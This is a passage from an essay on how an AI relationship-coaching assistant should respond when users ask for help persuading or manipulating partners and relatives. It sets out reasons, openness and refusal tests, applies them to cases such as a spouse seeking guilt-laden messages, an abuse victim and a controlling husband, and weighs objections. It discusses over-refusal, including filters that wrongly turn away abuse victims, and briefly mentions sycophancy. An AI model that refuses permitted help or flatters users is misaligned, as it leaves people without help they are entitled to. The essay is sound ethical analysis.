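The openness test is close to Annette Baier's test of trust, which Greenspan discusses. The business ethicist Alan Strudler similarly described one kind of manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Ana can apply the test by imagining that Ben reads the whole chat before he answers her. She doesn't have to show it to him. The message passes if he would still find her reasons convincing, even if he might be irritated that she asked an AI. Some kind acts, such as planning a surprise party, fail the test, so a failure is a reason to look more closely and doesn't prove that anyone did wrong.

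The refusal test comes from the pressure account. It depends on the difference between a consequence Ana reports, such as her own sadness, and one she creates to get her way. Cass Sunstein, who has proposed a legal right against manipulation, writes about "sludge", which means deliberately making an option harder than necessary so that people won't choose it. A wife who makes sure every refusal leads to an hour of argument is doing much the same.

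Repeated reminders can do harm even when each one is polite. Michael Cholbi suggests that manipulation can wear down people's resistance until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. He relies on the psychological theory of ego depletion, and large attempts to replicate the research behind it have found little effect. But giving in from tiredness is a familiar experience, and most people have agreed to something just so they could go to bed.

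The assistant should consider what the user would gain and who has less power when deciding how strictly to apply the other tests. Miller and Rollnick's rule against using motivational interviewing in pursuit of self-interest supports the first consideration, and Greenspan's discussion of compensatory manipulation supports the second. The assistant should be strictest with a user who would gain a lot from a decision that belongs partly or wholly to someone else, and most lenient with a user who can't safely speak openly.

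The account test is a response to the research on sycophancy, and it resembles the American psychologists' standard on giving opinions of people they haven't examined. It limits what the assistant should claim about Ben more than what it may write for Ana. After reading three paragraphs from her, the assistant can help her say how worried she is, but it can't tell her why he refused. An account is probably too one-sided if the user can't give the other person's reasons, or if it includes nothing to that person's credit.

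### Four responses

The assistant can respond in four ways.

| Response | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Help | The message passes the reasons, openness and refusal tests |
| Help while raising the third party's view | The message passes, but the user has much to gain or the account leaves the other person out |
| Offer another draft | The message fails a test, but the user can get what they need without the part that fails |
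| Decline the tactic | The user specifically wants the lie, the trap or the pressure |

Raising the third party's view usually takes one question, such as "What did Ben say when he refused?" In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the new Model Spec says that if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. The assistant should be equally careful about guessing what Ben thinks.

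When the assistant offers another draft, it should say what it changed and why. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to give users a watered-down version of a task without telling them, and it wants Claude to be open about declining, like a "transparent conscientious objector". In relationship coaching, an assistant that silently removed the guilt from Ana's message would also be steering her without her knowledge, which is the kind of treatment it was trying to spare Ben.

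An assistant can decline a tactic and still talk about the problem. If Ana wants to tell Ben that her brother has refused to help, the assistant can decline to write that and offer to help her ask her brother.

### Applying the tests to Ana

Ana's stake and her account are the same in all five approaches. She has a lot to gain from a decision that belongs to both of them, neither of them clearly has more power, and the assistant has heard only from her. The other three tests give different results.

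| Approach | Reasons | Openness | Refusal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: explains and asks | Passes | Passes | Passes | Help |
| B: gentler, when he is rested | Passes | Passes if the tone helps him listen | Passes | Help while raising Ben's view |
| C: guilt about his father | Fails unless she thinks the guilt is deserved and relevant | Probably fails | Doubtful | Offer another draft |
| D: false story about her brother | Fails | Fails | Passes | Decline the tactic |
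| E: nightly reminders, coldness | Fails | Mostly passes | Fails | Decline the tactic |

No single test is right in every case. Ben could still refuse freely after hearing the false story in D, and E works even though he can see exactly what Ana is doing.

In A, Ana already asks Ben what worries him, so the assistant doesn't need to bring up his view. In B, it should ask what he said the last two times, because a gentle message that ignores his reasons will probably get a third refusal.

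In C, the assistant should leave Ben's father out unless Ana sincerely thinks the comparison is relevant. If she does, it could suggest something like "I remember how you felt after your dad died, and I'm afraid we'll feel like that about Mum. Is it unfair of me to compare them?" That is still painful to read, but Ben can reply that the comparison is unfair.

In E, the assistant shouldn't plan the reminders or the coldness. It can help Ana tell Ben once that she is angry, and suggest that they agree on a day to discuss it again. She can still bring it up after two refusals.

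Ana may have typed only "How can I get him to agree?" This is an ordinary way to ask for help and isn't evidence of bad intentions. The assistant should suggest A or B without warning her about manipulation.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when a case is difficult. D and E are open to the same criticism. The five cases below are harder.

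### Placating a violent partner

Nadia's husband hits her when he is angry. She is late home from seeing a lawyer, and she asks for a text that will calm him and explain where she was. The text will have to flatter him and include a lie, so it fails the reasons and openness tests as clearly as D does.

The assistant should write it anyway. Nadia wants to avoid a beating, and her husband has made it dangerous for her to tell the truth. This is as good a case for compensatory manipulation as there could be. Unlike Ana's lie, Nadia's also doesn't get her husband to give up anything he has a right to keep.

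Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should by default give basic safety information or refer people to emergency services when someone's life is at risk, whatever an app's maker has told it. For Nadia, this might mean the number of a domestic violence helpline and a warning that her husband may be able to read the chat. If she is in a hurry, the assistant should give her the text first. It should not promise that the text will work, because Nadia can judge better than it can what calms her husband, and a wrong guess could get her hurt.

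### A parent with dementia who still drives

Peter is 81, has dementia, and still drives. His daughter Ruth wants him to stop and asks for help with a story about the car being at the garage.

Honesty may still work. A diagnosis of dementia doesn't show that someone can no longer understand reasons, and some people in the early stages can drive safely for a while. The assistant should ask what Peter says about it, and whether a doctor or driving assessor has seen him, since they could judge him in person. It could draft a conversation that begins with what he would lose, such as his Thursday card game, and offers him a lift there. The conversation can also be frightening if his driving is dangerous, because telling him that he could kill a child would give him a justified fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative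 if they are about to do something seriously wrong.

But Peter may agree and then forget by the morning. The reasons test depends on a person being able to remember and weigh reasons, and if Peter no longer can, no message will pass it. Other people on the road could also die, and they have no say in what Ruth tells him. If she has tried honesty and can't just move the car, the assistant should help with the garage story. It would be justified but regrettable, like the made-up story in Baron's example of the drunk brother.

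The permission covers only the danger. If Ruth then uses the same diagnosis to ask how to get Peter to sign over his house, she stands to gain a lot and needs a lawyer who will speak to him separately. The assistant should not help her make up a story about the transfer.

### A controlling user who sounds reasonable

Greg writes politely that his wife Leila comes home from work exhausted, and asks for a gentle message suggesting that she go part-time. A week later, he wants to tell her that one of her friends is a bad influence. Then he asks how to suggest that having her salary paid into his account would be simpler.

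Each message could pass the reasons, openness and refusal tests. Greg may believe everything he writes, and Leila can say no. The problem is that all three changes would make her more dependent on him. Only the stake and power test is likely to reveal this, and only if the assistant looks at the requests together.

After the first request, the assistant has no grounds for suspicion, and Anthropic rightly doesn't want Claude to assume bad intent unnecessarily. The assistant can still seek Leila's view by drafting a question instead of a proposal, such as "You've seemed worn out lately. How are things at work?" Responses like this are valuable because they don't disadvantage an honest husband and give a controlling one very little, so the assistant doesn't have to work out which kind of husband he is.

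After the third request, the AI should tell Greg what his suggestions have in common and decline to write the message about her salary. To do this, it has to remember the earlier chats. The new Model Spec includes guidance on how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand the user's intentions. OpenAI seems to have meant this mainly to serve users better, but it could also protect people like Leila.

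Greg could get around this by starting a new account or using a different assistant for each request. Any test that looks only at what the user types will miss many controlling users.

### An apology the user doesn't feel

Tom missed his sister's wedding because of a work trip and would do the same again. Their mother wants them to reconcile by Christmas, so he asks an AI coach for a heartfelt apology to give his sister. The apology fails the reasons test because she would be forgiving him on the basis of remorse he doesn't feel.

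The assistant should offer another draft and ask Tom what he does regret. "I'm sorry you were hurt" is true but tends to make things worse, because it sounds like an apology but treats her feelings as the problem. He might be able to say, "I'd probably still have gone, but I hate that it hurt you so much, and I miss you." She may not forgive him for that, but if she does, she will know that he would probably still have gone.

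Suppose Tom replies that he just wants a normal apology. Declining, as the assistant did with D, seems excessive here, even though a strict reading of the tests calls for it. Ana's lie could change how Ben lives for ten years, whereas Tom's would mostly help the family get through lunch, and people sometimes come to mean an apology after making it. The assistant should tell Tom once that his sister will take the apology as regret, and then write it. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to tell even white lies, but that rule covers what Claude itself says to the people it interacts with, and here Tom is the one apologising.

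The answer would be different if Tom had hit his wife and wanted an apology that would bring her home. She could be in danger if she believed him, so the assistant should decline to write anything meant to get her back.

### Dating scripts

Sam has met Priya on a dating app. He pastes each of her messages into the chat and asks what to say next.

Help with Sam's profile and first few messages is fine. Most people expect a little strategy at that stage, and nobody learns much about a stranger from an opening line. But after three weeks Priya thinks she is getting to know Sam, and what she likes may be mostly the assistant's jokes and questions. Even if every message were friendly and true, the series would fail the openness test, because she would probably lose interest if she knew the assistant was supplying them.

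A reasonable sign that the assistant is helping too much is that it supplies opinions and feelings Sam hasn't expressed. No exact number of messages marks that point. The assistant should then ask what he thought of Priya's story about her brother and tidy up his answer. OpenAI's value of human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, supports this. Sam also has a practical reason to agree, since he will eventually have to talk to Priya himself over dinner.

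Sam does no harm by waiting a few hours before one reply to avoid looking too keen. But the assistant should decline to write a schedule of warmth and silence meant to make Priya anxious, because it fails the refusal test.

An AI relationship coach should be strictest when Sam asks for tactics to get Priya to sleep with him. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines a patient's consent, and a person's consent to sex matters at least as much. The coach can help Sam tell Priya that he is attracted to her or ask her what she wants, but it should not give him a plan for overcoming her hesitation.

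### Does this police adults?

Ana is an adult, and what she says to her husband is her own business. A software company has no obvious right to decide which of her sentences are fair. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* includes a related worry, that if OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

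An AI coach that declines to write a message doesn't stop Ana from sending it, since she can type the story about her brother herself in less than a minute. Few people would call it policing if a friend refused to help her. Ben is an adult too, and helping Ana deceive him doesn't protect his freedom to decide who lives in his house.

The comparison with a friend is limited, though, because a friend's scruples affect only a few people, while a popular assistant's standards affect how hundreds of millions of people argue with their families. Those families disagree about what is fair, and a developer in San Francisco shouldn't settle the question for all of them. Some believe a son who won't take in a widowed parent ought to feel ashamed, while others would find it outrageous to bring this up.

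For that reason, the assistant should apply the reasons test using Ana's beliefs about what Ben ought to feel, not the developer's. But a selfish user who thinks he deserves everything will pass the test, like Noggle's sincere sulker. The refusal test catches some of those cases because it doesn't depend on whether the user thinks he is right.

The objection is correct about small matters. A man who wants to sound more excited than he is about a weekend with his in-laws should get the message he asked for without a discussion of authenticity. Even when more is at stake, the assistant should state its concern once and drop it. A user who gets a lecture will probably go elsewhere, and then nobody will prompt them to consider what Ben thinks.

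### Can the assistant know enough to judge?

The assistant often doesn't need to know who is right. If Ana writes that the story about her brother is false, the problem is in her request. If she hides that it's false, the assistant will write D for her, and the responsibility is almost entirely hers.

When the right response depends on facts that the assistant can't check, it should consider how much harm it would do by believing a false story. Let *p* be the probability that the user's account is true, *B* the benefit of helping if it is, and *H* the harm of helping if it isn't. Helping is better than not helping when

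*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently *p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

Suppose that helping Nadia has a benefit of 10 if her husband is violent and a harm of 1 if he isn't, since a peaceful man would then get a flattering text and a lie about where his wife has been. (These numbers and the ones below are invented.) The assistant should help if the chance that she is telling the truth is more than 1 in 11, or about 9%.

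Suppose Greg says he wants control of Leila's salary because she gambles. Helping him might save the family's money if she does (a benefit of 5), but it would let him trap her if she doesn't (a harm of 10). The assistant would need to be more than two-thirds sure that she gambles for the expected benefit to outweigh the expected harm, and it can't reasonably be that sure after hearing only from Greg. It could instead help him suggest that they see a debt adviser together, which would be useful if she gambles and fairly harmless if she doesn't.

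The calculation is only as reliable as its numbers, and nobody can measure the harm to a trapped wife on a scale of 1 to 10. But it shows why an assistant can believe Nadia and question Greg without assuming that women are more honest than men. If Nadia asked for help controlling her husband's salary, the assistant would apply the same threshold to her as to Greg.

### Will victims be refused help?

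This is the most serious of the three objections. People in danger often ask for the same help as people who manipulate, such as how to hide where they have been, predict someone's moods or find words that will calm him down. Anthropic warns Claude against judging a request harmful by its superficial features, which are nearly identical in these two cases.

Suppose 10,000 people ask an assistant to help them hide something from a partner, and 200 of them are controlling or abusive. A filter that catches 80% of those 200 and wrongly blocks 5% of everyone else would block 160 controlling or abusive people and 490 others. About three-quarters of the refusals would therefore go to the wrong people, some of whom would be hiding bruises or a bus ticket from an abusive partner. Any imperfect filter has a similar problem when the people it is meant to catch are rare.

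This is a good reason to decline only when the user has made the harmful tactic clear, and otherwise to prefer questions and alternative drafts. A victim can answer an unnecessary question in a few seconds, but wrongly refusing her could do much more harm. Developers could write similarly worded test conversations for victims and controlling partners, and publish how often the assistant refuses the victims and helps the controlling partners. Anthropic already gives Claude more specific guidelines for some kinds of request, and may publish some of them with examples of hard cases, so it could add relationship coaching cases without rewriting the constitution.

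An exception for people who say they are being abused should also cover those who only describe signs of abuse, because many victims don't use that word. A woman might write, "He gets a bit stressed if I'm late, so how should I word this?" The assistant should write her text straight away, and then perhaps ask what he does when he is stressed.
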